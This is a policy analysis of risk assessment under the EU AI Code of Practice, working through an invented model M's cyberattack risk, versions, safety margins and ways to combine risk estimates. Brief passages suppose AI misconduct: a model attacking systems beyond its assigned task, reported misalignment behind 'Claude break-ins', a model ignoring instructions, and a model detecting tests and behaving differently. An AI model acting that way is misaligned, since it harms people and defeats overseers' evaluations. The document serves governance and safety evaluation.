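Capability scores can miss a model that has become more inclined to do harm without becoming more capable. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks (standard tests for harmful outputs and behaviour). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it is outside advice based on the Code's third draft. The trigger is meant for deciding which models should count as carrying systemic risk, though it could also apply to repeated checks on one model.

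Under the proposal, every general-purpose model would go through a cheap screening made up of capability benchmarks and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, possibly with simulated users. Models above a capability threshold and models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would also go through more expensive safety benchmarks for particular risks. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold. Vanschoren also suggests updating the safety benchmarks about every six months, because fixed tests become obsolete as models improve.

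For M, the extra tests could catch a change that a capability score doesn't measure. A round of training in month 5 might leave M's hacking score at 54 but make M more likely to attack systems outside its assigned task. A developer that tracked only the score would have no reason to investigate.

The tests themselves are the weak point. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks also contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Anthropic's pre-release audits failed to reveal how severe the misalignment behind the Claude break-ins was. A good result on a behavioural test therefore does not justify delaying the next check, though a bad result is a good reason to investigate.

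Using the dual trigger to classify models also poses a legal problem. The AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a weaker model with harmful tendencies might fall outside the definition unless the Commission designated it individually.

### The full assessment, step by step

In the full assessment, the developer identifies M's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The following example applies these steps to the risk of cyberattacks. All the figures for M are invented.

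**Identification.** The developer lists the harms that M could cause to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on what it knows about similar models, on past incidents and near misses, and on information from the AI Office. It then considers what could give rise to each risk, such as M's abilities, tendencies or tools, and how the harm would happen. A risk is more likely to be systemic if, for example, a few attackers could cause disproportionate damage. Cyberattacks are always on the list because they are one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

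**Scenarios.** The developer works out how each listed risk could become real. In one scenario, a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills uses M through the API to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, then shuts down several hospitals' systems and demands a ransom. Testers can use this description to decide which attackers to imitate, and the developer can put numbers on the chain of events. Under the Code, the number and detail of scenarios need only be "appropriate", so a developer could leave out an awkward one.

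**Information from outside the model.** The developer needs some facts that don't depend on M, and can gather them by searching incident databases, interviewing security staff and looking at what rival models already offer. For the hospital scenario, the developer wants to know how many such groups are active, how often they succeed without M, and how long hospitals take to install software fixes. These facts help testers choose realistic tasks and supply some of the numbers for the later estimate.

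**Evaluations.** Testers now examine M itself, using methods that must be at least state of the art. They must be as good at eliciting M's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must give M the tools it is likely to have in use. They also do open-ended testing in case M has abilities nobody thought to look for. With its safeguards off, M solves half of the hacking tasks that take a typical expert 12 hours. Attempts to misuse M still get its help 40% of the time when the safeguards are on.

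**Risk modelling.** The developer uses these results to estimate actual harm. It starts with the number of groups that would try the hospital attack and multiplies it by the share that get through each step, counting only the groups that passed the previous step.

| | Original safeguards | Stronger safeguards | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that get M's help | 40% | 10% | 100% |
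| Share of those that find a usable flaw | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that complete the attack | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The risk model may also show that more testing is needed. CSET notes that findings from risk modelling should inform the design of evaluations. If most attacks in the hospital scenario turned out to fail at the last step, testers would need to find out whether M could help attackers with that step.

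**Estimation.** The developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. With the original safeguards, it expects 0.4 successful attacks a year, or one every two and a half years, each causing €50 million to €200 million in damage. Under the Code, it could instead use words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Using words may be more honest when data are limited, but numbers make it easier to see which assumptions matter. Here the result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

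**Risk tiers.** The developer then turns to the criteria in its Framework, which must include risk tiers for the four compulsory risks. These tiers are measurable levels of risk defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the developer must describe the safeguards each tier requires.

METR's template has two tiers for cyberattacks. A model enters the lower tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a median expert 8 hours. The threshold for the upper tier is 40 hours. M can do this for 12-hour tasks, so it is in the lower tier. Before releasing M, its developer would need to train it to refuse harmful requests, add filters against them, and set up monitoring for criminal use and identity checks for customers who want advanced hacking abilities. The template also calls for strong protection against theft of the weights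 before development begins, so a developer has to forecast the model's tier before training it. The Code also requires the Framework to include an estimate of when the company will exceed the highest tier its models have reached.

**Safety margin.** Developers must allow for improvements after the tests, abilities that testers missed, and safeguards that stop working. M's developer assumes that better elicitation could double the 12 hours and that later improvements could increase the result by another 50%. That gives 12 × 2 × 1.5 = 36 hours, just below the upper tier. To allow for error in the estimated number of attacks, the developer doubles the estimate and accepts a result of at most 0.25 attacks a year. With the original safeguards, the doubled estimate is 0.8, so the risk is unacceptable.

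**Decision.** The developer cannot release M in this state. It adds identity checks and better filters, then assesses the risk again. Now only 10% of attempts get M's help, the doubled figure is 0.2, and the risk is acceptable. The developer can release M only if it also finds M's other systemic risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable, and it must restrict advanced hacking features to customers it has checked. If the new safeguards had failed, it would have had to restrict M further, perhaps to a few trusted partners, or not release it.

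A developer must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Suppose the tools planned for month 12 would double the length of the hacking tasks that M can solve. With the margin included, that length would rise from 36 to 72 hours, well into the upper tier. The developer should therefore prepare the safeguards for that tier before it adds the tools.

The 10% success rate is the weakest number in this assessment. If someone published a reliable way around M's filters and half of all attempts succeeded, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year without any change to M. Under the Code, the more a decision depends on particular safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer has to test them, including by trying to defeat them.

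### Which earlier results still count

The Code lets companies reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so M's developer could reuse the list of risks, the hospital scenario and the research on attackers from an assessment several months old, with some updating. Quick checks are harder to reuse because they do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations. A quick result from month 4 may only help testers decide where to look more closely in month 8.

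Results become outdated for different reasons. M's test scores become less reliable once the developer trains M further, gives it tools or lets it use more computing power for each answer. Facts about criminals and hospitals can go out of date while M stays the same. An incident may also show that a test did not resemble real use, or better test methods may appear.

Evidence that a model can do something generally lasts longer than evidence that it cannot. If M could break into a test network in month 5, it can probably still do so in month 8. If it failed in month 5, it might have succeeded with just a better prompt. The developer should also compare M with the last fully assessed version, because ten changes that each add 1 point to the cyberattack test would together use up the 10-point margin.

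A developer can sometimes rely on the assessment of a different model. Under the Code, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different scenarios and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. M's smaller version in month 15 would be a natural candidate, with M as the reference. The developer would still have to identify the risks and run the benchmarks, but it would not need outside evaluators. If M later lost its status as a safe reference, the developer would have six months to find another one or do the work it had skipped.

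A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a safe reference even if it never had a full assessment. The developer only needs to know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This rule is generous, since models were often not tested thoroughly at the time. The harm is limited, though, because a new model can benefit only if it is about as capable as the old one or less capable.

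### The Model Report

The developer presents its conclusions to the AI Office in a Model Report. The central part is a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margins. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For M, these would include the new tools and a widely known way around the filters. The developer also explains in the report how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

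The European Commission requires every test result that matters for understanding the risks, an account of how testers ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. From these samples, the AI Office could tell whether M failed a hacking task because it lacked the ability, it refused, or the test software had a bug. The developer also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hospital scenario, these risks are 0.1 and 1.0 attacks a year, respectively. Other parts of the report describe M's training, intended behaviour, versions, safeguards and security, and the developer's plans for the next six months.

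The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, but the interim report does not have to include the test results. People could therefore be using M for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence. Even a report sent on time may arrive on the day of release, and the developer does not have to wait for approval.

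### Developers choose their own limits

M's developer chose 0.25 hospital attacks a year as its limit. With a limit of one attack a year, M would have passed with its original safeguards. One could object that an assessment means little if the company being assessed decides what counts as a pass. To guard against this, the Code requires developers to justify their tiers and explain how using them keeps the risks acceptable.

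Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that this leaves developers to decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. Some choices that look technical are judgements about which mistake would be worse. When OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. This can overstate a model's abilities, but counting refusals as failures can miss a dangerous one. OpenAI made the cautious choice and partly disclosed it, but was not required to present it as a value judgement.

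How refusals are counted can determine a model's tier. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks that each take an expert 8 hours, solves 44, fails 46 and refuses 10. If refusals count as successes, it scores 54% and enters the lower tier in METR's template. If they count as failures, it scores 44% and stays below that tier, so it needs fewer safeguards.

The duty to justify does rule out some evasions. Because tiers must be measurable, M's developer could not simply promise to release M once its experts felt comfortable. The Framework must also be state of the art, so a developer that put its upper tier at 400 hours when others used 40 would need to explain why. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures.

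The AI Office will spot unusual limits more easily if it can compare companies. That is difficult at present. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements. Companies would still choose their own limits, but they would record their choices and reasons for each point on the list, so the Office could see which companies were consistent outliers.

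Setting limits in advance helps less than it might, because a developer can update its Framework if it records how and why. After a disappointing result in month 8, M's developer could try to raise its limit from 0.25 to 1. The AI Office would receive the new Framework within five business days of the company approving it, and could reasonably reject an explanation that contained no new evidence about the risk. The Office would find it harder to object if every developer had chosen a lenient limit from the start, because no company would stand out and no test can establish how many attacks on hospitals people should have to accept.

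## Counting all versions of a model together

M's developer judged the risk of hospital attacks acceptable for one version of M, which it was about to offer through its API. By month 15, the developer has five versions in use. One is more capable than the version it tested, some have weaker safeguards, and one has ten times as many users.

### What "model" means in the Code

When a company assesses systemic risk under the European Commission's Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that "in aggregate" constitute the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. In the Code's glossary, "including" always introduces a minimum list, so an old version with few users and a known weakness would also count if it added to the risk.

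When a company compares models, "model" means a single version. Companies compare versions because they can skip parts of an assessment if a version is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. They also do so to decide whether the weights need protection, since the Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

Neither meaning works for both purposes. If "model" always meant a single version, M's developer could assess the API version and ignore the copy without refusal training that its own staff use. If it always meant all the versions together, comparing a new version with "M" would have no clear result, because M's versions have different scores. The developer could choose M's most dangerous version for the comparison, which would make almost any new version look safe. The security rule would also give the wrong result.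 Suppose a free downloadable model outperforms M's smaller version at everything and is still weaker than M itself. Someone who stole the smaller version would gain nothing new, so it makes sense to exempt that version and keep protecting the others.

The European Commission treats everything that a provider makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. It does so because companies constantly make small changes to their models and sometimes sell a heavily retrained one as new, and the Commission does not think anyone can yet draw a good line between the two. As a result, outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. A version released today might have until August 2027 to comply if an earlier version went on the market before 2 August 2025.

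Under the rule, it also matters how M's developer produces the smaller version. If the developer cuts down M's weights, the result is a version of M. If it trains a small model from scratch on M's outputs, it has probably started a new pre-training run and made a separate model. The two small models could be equally dangerous, but only the cut-down one would clearly count toward M's total.

### Model M's five versions

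The table describes M's versions in month 15, assuming that the smaller one comes from M's weights. As before, the figures are invented. Capability is the number of hours an expert would need for the hacking tasks that each version solves half the time with its safeguards off.

| Version | Capability | Safeguards | Users | Exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 12 hours | No refusal training; the company logs staff activity | 400 employees | Weights sit on research computers that many staff can reach |
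| General API | 12 hours | Refusals and strong filters | 2 million | Weights sit on guarded servers |
| Vetted experts | 12 hours, with extra training in biology | Identity checks, but few refusals in the expert's field | 500 | Same servers, but an attacker could steal an expert's login instead |
| Extra tools | 24 hours | Refusals, stronger filters and limits on the tools | 200,000 | Same servers, with more software to break into |
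| Smaller and cheaper | 3 hours | Refusals and cheap, weaker filters | 20 million | Copies sit in many data centres, and one good desktop computer can run them |

If the developer tested only the strongest public version, the one with extra tools, it would learn about M's greatest hacking ability and about one set of safeguards. It would learn nothing about what a disgruntled employee could do with the internal version, which never refuses. A thief who copied the internal weights would not have to remove any safeguards either.

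A weak model can carry as much risk as a strong one. In the hospital scenario, the API version leads to 0.1 attacks a year. Suppose the same 20 groups try the smaller version. Its cheaper filters let through 40% of attempts instead of 10%, but only 5% of the groups it helps find a usable flaw, instead of 20%. If a quarter of the groups that find a flaw still complete the attack, the smaller version also leads to 20 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.1 attacks a year. If its low price attracts 40 groups instead of 20, the figure rises to 0.2. The developer doubles this to allow for error, which gives 0.4, above the limit of 0.25.

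However, fully testing every version would be wasteful. Testing five versions for four compulsory risks, at 20 business days for each combination, would take one team 400 business days, or more than a year and a half. Several teams could share the work, but the Code already makes allowances for companies that search for qualified outside evaluators and can't find any. Researchers at the European Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre say that evaluations that give better insight into a model's risks tend to need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems.

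The developer would also repeat much of the work, because four of M's versions have nearly the same weights. It could instead measure hacking ability once, on a copy with the new tools and no safeguards. If that copy fails at a task, the other versions will probably fail too. The developer would then test each version's safeguards separately, since these differ, and run quick benchmarks on the smaller version.

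This shortcut has limits. The experts' version had extra training in biology and might be better at it than the copy the developer tested, so it needs its own biology evaluation. A test of ability also doesn't show how a version tends to behave. The smaller version is worse at hacking than M but might ignore its instructions more often.

### Versions that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work, one risk at a time, for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have had a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, unless the model was on the market before the Code was published. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about the reference model if it made the model itself or has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights. A rival's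 closed model would therefore rarely qualify, even if its benchmark scores were well known.

The developer compares the new version with the reference on scenarios, benchmark scores and other known differences. The benchmarks can be lightweight but must be state of the art and cover both general ability and the particular risk. If the developer is unsure about the reference or the measurements, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

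If the version qualifies, some duties fall away and others remain.

| Duty | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders before release | Falls away for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Falls away for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Falls away if the version qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Falls away |
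| Public summary of the Framework | Falls away if all the company's models qualify |
| Risk identification, benchmarks, the decision on whether risks are acceptable, the Model Report and incident reporting | Remain |

A version qualifies for each risk separately, but the Code does not specify how many risks it must qualify for before the public summary of its Model Report becomes unnecessary. The sensible reading is that it must qualify for all of them. Otherwise, a developer could avoid publishing a version's cyber risks because the version was harmless in chemistry.

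M's smaller version easily passes the benchmark test for cyberattacks, with 3 hours against 12. But it does not qualify for the exemption, because its weaker filters are a known difference that materially increases the risk. With the API version's filters, it would lead to only 0.025 attacks a year if 20 groups tried, and the developer could reasonably claim the exemption.

If 100 groups tried, however, the figure would be 0.125, more than for the API version. Appendix 2 lists differences in capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, but not in the number of users. The developer would therefore have to identify the problem under the catch-all condition that it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. METR's template is better here because it also lists differences in deployment.

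### Whether small exemptions can add up

Suppose M's developer releases ten specialised versions and shows that each is as safe as M. The total risk barely changes if the same 20 criminal groups switch between them, but it could be several times higher if each version attracts new groups. Comparing each version with M does not show which is happening.

The developer still has to answer that question when it assesses M as a whole, because all ten versions contribute to M's aggregate risk. The protection is weaker if the ten are separate models. Under the Code, a company decides whether the risks from each model are acceptable, but it is not explicitly required to add up the risks from all its models. The AI Office could try to add them up, since it receives a Model Report for each model, including the reasons for any exemption. Outsiders could not, because the company would not have to publish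 the summaries.

Small increases in capability could also add up if each exempt version could serve as the reference for the next. Appendix 2 seems to rule this out, because a new reference must have completed the full assessment and an exempt version has skipped parts of it. A company could argue that it completed the assessment in a reduced form. The AI Office should reject that argument, because otherwise the safety margin would protect only against sudden jumps in capability.

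If someone publishes a way around M's filters in month 16, M may no longer count as safe, and all ten versions that use it as their reference would lose their exemptions at once. The developer would then have six months to find another reference or do the skipped work for all ten. During those months, it could not keep selling a version it knew to be too dangerous, because the Code's ban on proceeding with unacceptable risk would still apply.

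### When one report covers several models

M's versions share a Model Report because they are one model. In it, the developer describes each version it sells or uses, explains how the versions differ in risks and safeguards, and compares their test scores.

A developer may also write a single report for separate models if readers could not understand how it assessed and reduced the risks of one without information about the others. For example, a single report could cover M and a small model trained from scratch on M's outputs, if the developer relied on M as the reference and used the same filters for both. Two unrelated models released in the same week would need separate reports, though the developer can still refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it.

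A joint report makes shared weaknesses easier to see, such as four models relying on the same filter. It could also hide gaps in testing if the developer presented a result for one model as though it applied to all of them. The AI Office would need to check which version each test used.

### The version for vetted experts

Companies used to restrict their most advanced models mainly for commercial reasons, offering them as premium products, according to Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models*. Anthropic, however, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to reduce misuse. A company that uses vetting as a safeguard needs to assess how well it works.

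GovAI's October 2026 study of biological risk found that evaluations have mostly covered standard releases, while trusted-access programmes, which give approved users more of a model's abilities, receive less consistent attention. The study also found that outsiders can see little of how developers monitor biological risks and respond to worrying findings, before and after release.

Tests of M's other versions can't fill this gap. Tests of the API version show what strangers can get despite strong filters, and tests of the internal version show what anyone could get with no refusals. The risk from the experts' version is somewhere between the two and depends on who gets access. If a dangerous person obtains one of 500 logins each year, that person has nearly unrestricted help with biology.

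NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and practices for verifying users. It concerns specialised biological tools, but M's developer could vet its experts in much the same way. NTI adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. The developer could learn far more about 500 named experts than about 2 million API customers.

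But vetting does little to prevent accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI may increase the number of under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who work with dangerous materials outside or at the margins of normal safety rules. Most of them mean no harm and could pass an identity check. The biological risk that the Code requires developers to assess covers accidents as well as attacks, so M's developer has to include accidents in its total.

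The October study makes nine recommendations, of which GovAI gives priority to five:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes.
- Set up processes for monitoring biological risk after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents.
- Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to defeat them.
- Link each capability threshold to a named response.
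- Report in a standard format how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work.

For M, this would mean testing the experts' version with its own safeguards and deciding in advance what would happen if, for example, the model could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Some of the nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Testing trusted access should not have to wait for either, because the Code's definition of "model" already covers every version that contributes to the risk. A standard format is harder for one company to introduce alone, since its value comes from others using it too.

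### Changes and products from other companies

Other companies also create versions of M by fine-tuning it on their own data or building it into products with other software. Only M's developer has to assess the systemic risk of these versions, unless a company changes M enough to become a provider, roughly by using more than a third of the compute originally used to train M.

The developer sees only part of what these companies do. Suppose a security firm sells a product that uses M to plan attacks on test networks, a rival developer's model to write the code, and the firm's own scanner to find vulnerable computers. M's developer can see the requests for plans, but not the code or the targets. The rival sees only the requests for code. Each developer could test its own model and conclude that the model can't carry out a full attack, even though the product can. If the firm downloaded M's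 weights and ran them on its own computers, M's developer wouldn't even see the requests for plans.

Under the Code, developers must still consider the software that others can reasonably be expected to combine with their models. They must test a model with tools like those in the products they plan. They must also test it with tools like those in products they know others have built on similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model. In the Model Report, they explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and what they are unsure of.

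These duties depend heavily on what the developer knows. It must keep a detailed description of how M fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". It must specifically monitor M inside its own products, but there is no matching rule for products that customers build. Developers normally have 14 days to answer a customer's request for information needed to understand the model, but the Code does not require customers to tell developers what they have built. The developer must make it easy for customers to report serious incidents, and it can require more from them in its contracts.

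CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office showed companies how information about real-world use can complement pre-release tests. For M, such information could show that many customers are connecting the model to hacking tools, but not how well the finished products work.

If the developer adds up only the risks it can observe, it counts all the others as zero. It would do better to examine a sample of its customers' products, rebuild the most worrying ones and test M inside them. If M solved 30-hour hacking tasks in one of these, the 24-hour result from the developer's own version with tools would no longer be M's upper limit. The developer's usual allowances for better elicitation and later improvements would raise the new result to 30 × 2 × 1.5 = 90 hours, far into the upper risk tier.

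## Combining separate risk estimates into an overall judgement

A model's developer ends up with a separate estimate for each danger the model poses across its stages and versions. The developer must also find the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice gives no formula for deciding this, so the developer chooses its own method and justifies it in its Framework.

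Showing that each risk is acceptable does not show that the total is. If it did, the requirement to judge the total would add nothing, and a developer could pass by dividing its risks more finely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack in the coming year, and the developer's limit for each risk is 0.5%. The model would exceed the limit if the developer listed this as one risk, but it would pass if the developer listed attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids as separate risks of 0.5% each.

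The table shows invented estimates for M in the coming year. A severe harm here means at least 50 deaths or €1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53.

| Source of danger | Chance of a severe harm | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 0.2% | €5 billion | €10 million |
| Internal use | 0.3% | €2 billion | €6 million |
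| General release | 0.5% | €1 billion | €5 million |
| Expert access | 0.4% | €3 billion | €12 million |

None of the four exceeds the 0.5% limit. Whether M passes as a whole depends on how the developer combines them.

### Four ways to judge the total

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the chance of danger i and sᵢ is the damage it would do. Σ adds all the terms and ∏ multiplies them.

| Rule | Formula | Result for M |
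|---|---|---|
| Take the worst case | Largest pᵢ | 0.5% |
| Add expected harms | Σ pᵢsᵢ | €33 million a year |
| Find the chance of at least one severe harm | 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) | 1.39% |
| Make a structured qualitative judgement | None | A reasoned decision by a panel |

The worst-case rule is simple, but it ignores the number of dangers. If M had ten more dangers at 0.5% each, the result would be the same.

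Expected harm accounts for both the number of harms and their severity. General release is the most likely source of a severe harm but contributes the least expected damage, so the developer might do better to spend additional money on vetting experts. However, the developer has to put a price on deaths and on damage to elections before it can add them to the cost of a cyberattack. Expected harm also treats a 3.3% chance of losing €1 billion as equal to a 0.01% chance of losing €330 billion, though many people would consider the second much worse.

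The third rule works out the chance that M gets through the year without any of the four harms, then subtracts it from 1:

1 − (0.998 × 0.997 × 0.995 × 0.996) = 0.0139, or 1.39%

An event counts as severe if it passes either threshold, so nobody has to put a price on a death. But the rule treats a €1 billion loss and a €100 billion loss alike. It also assumes that the four dangers are independent, so one happening would not make another more or less likely.

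In a structured qualitative judgement, a panel could ask which risks share a cause, which would make others worse and which the developer could not estimate at all. It would then apply a rule chosen in advance, for example that M cannot be released if two or more risks are close to their limits. This method suits risks such as large-scale manipulation, where any probability might be a guess. But two panels could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had made a mistake.

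Whether M passes also depends on the limit for the total. M's total risk of 1.39% would fail if the developer applied its 0.5% limit to the total as well, but would pass with an overall limit of 2%. It seems more logical to decide first how much risk to accept from M as a whole, and then divide that among the dangers. If the overall limit were 0.5%, four equal shares would be 0.125% each, and the estimates for all four of M's dangers would be too high.

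Under the Code, the developer also sets the limit on acceptable risk, whereas in some industries regulators set it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

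### Dangers that share a cause

M's four dangers are unlikely to be independent. A way around M's filters might work on both the general version and the experts' version, and a dishonest employee could misuse M or sell its weights.

Even if the developer knows nothing about these links, the chance of at least one severe harm must lie within a certain range:

largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ the smaller of 1 and Σpᵢ

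For M, the chance of at least one harm in a year is between 0.5% and 1.4%. It would be 0.5% if the other three harms happened only in years when the general release also caused one. It would be 1.4% if no two harms happened in the same year. If the harms were independent, the chance would be 1.39%, which is near the top of the range because all the probabilities are small. If each of the four probabilities were 40%, the range would be 40% to 100%, and the chance assuming independence would be 87%.

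The upper end of the range, which is the sum of the separate probabilities, can serve as a first check. If the sum is below the overall limit, so is the overall risk, however the dangers are linked. A developer can add the probabilities quickly and needs to study the links only if the sum is too high. The result depends on how accurate the individual estimates are.

Links between dangers also affect how likely several harms are to happen together. If M's four dangers were independent, the chance of two or more severe harms in the same year would be about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. If they were linked as tightly as possible, it would be 0.4%, or one in 250. The expected number of severe harms is 0.014 a year in both cases. A developer that looked only at the chance of at least one harm would consider the tightly linked dangers safer, at 0.5% against 1.39%, and would miss that they are far more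 likely to cause two or more harms in the same year.

When every step in a chain must succeed, treating the steps as independent makes the risk look too low if they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. If it is good, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is bad, 10% of the time. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so assuming independence gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true probability is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 33%.

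*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Modelling every link is rarely practical, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. For M, assessors would probably need to model only the two or three most important shared causes, such as a failure of the filters, and could use the range for everything else.

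### One flaw behind every estimate

The developer's estimates of the four dangers might all be wrong for the same reason, even if the dangers are unrelated. The same team may have used the same test software for all four, or M may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw in the tests has made every estimate ten times too low. The expected number of severe harms a year is then:

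(0.9 × 0.014) + (0.1 × 0.14) = 0.0266

That is 1.9 times the original 0.014, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case that the tests were flawed. The chance of at least one severe harm rises from 1.39% to about 2.6%, so M would now exceed an overall limit of 2%.

Allowing for the chance that the developer's figures are too low also raises each separate risk estimate to 1.9 times its original value. This puts internal use at 0.57%, expert access at 0.76% and general release at 0.95%. Only theft, at 0.38%, is still within the 0.5% limit. The original figures remain the developer's best guess and have a 90% chance of being right, but they leave out the 10% chance that the risks are higher, which accounts for more than half of each revised estimate.

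If the developer doubled every estimate as a safety margin, as it did for the hospital attacks, the margin would slightly more than cover the average effect of the flaw. But if the flaw turned out to be real, the doubled estimates would still be five times too low.

### Why repeated checks help less than they seem to

Developers often run several checks to guard against a mistake in one of them. M's developer might run a quick test in month 5 and a full evaluation in month 8, then ask outside evaluators to run another evaluation. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance could be as high as 20%, in which case the second and third checks would add nothing.

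The checks' failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose a shared flaw makes all three checks miss the ability 10% of the time, and in the remaining cases each check independently misses it about 11% of the time. Each check still has a 20% chance of missing the ability, but the chance that all three miss it is about 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% it would be if their failures were fully independent.

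A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, since the chance of missing the ability would still be 10%. A check that missed it 40% of the time, but for entirely different reasons, would reduce the chance to about 4%. The developer should therefore choose a less accurate check that works differently over another accurate one of the same kind. For example, outside evaluators who bring their own tasks and software are more useful than evaluators who rerun the developer's tests.

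### Updating the total on new evidence

The developer can revise its estimates when it learns something new. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much better it explains the evidence than the alternative does:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The developer began with a 10% chance that its tests were flawed, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose M then contributes to a severe harm during the year. The chance of at least one such harm was 13.3% if the tests were flawed and 1.39% if they were sound, so the harm was about 9.6 times as likely if the tests were flawed. Multiplying the original odds by 9.6 makes them roughly even, which raises the chance that the tests were flawed to about 51%. The expected number of severe harms in the next year rises from 0.0266 to about 0.079, even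 if M has not changed.

A year without severe harm should change the developer's estimate much less. Such a year was 87% likely even with flawed tests, so the chance of a flaw falls only from 10% to 8.9%. A clean first year is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Near misses are more informative because they are more common. If the developer expected two a month with sound tests and 20 with flawed ones, it would probably know after a month whether its tests were sound.

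#### Counting the same thing twice

Updating goes wrong if the developer counts the same evidence more than once. A customer might report an incident involving M, and a newspaper might describe the same incident a week later without naming the customer. If the developer treated the two reports as separate incidents, it would multiply the odds by 9.6 twice and conclude that its tests were 91% likely to be flawed, instead of 51%.

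Evaluators can also count one danger twice. Suppose two kinds of attack both depend on the same way around M's filters, which has a 10% chance of existing. If it exists, each kind of attack succeeds 80% of the time. If it doesn't, both fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.2²) = 9.6%. Someone who treated the attacks as independent, each with an overall 8% chance of success, would get 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%.

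Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating the shared step once instead of combining the totals for each path. They also leave out steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. For M, the developer needs to decide where each event belongs. If someone steals an expert's login and uses it to plan an attack, the developer could count that as theft or as expert access, but not as both.

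### Harms that lead to other harms

The sum of expected harms is too low if two harms would do more damage together than separately. Suppose an outbreak that began with the experts' version would cost €3 billion on its own, and a cyberattack through the general version would cost €1 billion. If the cyberattack shut down hospitals during the outbreak, the two might cost €12 billion instead of €4 billion.

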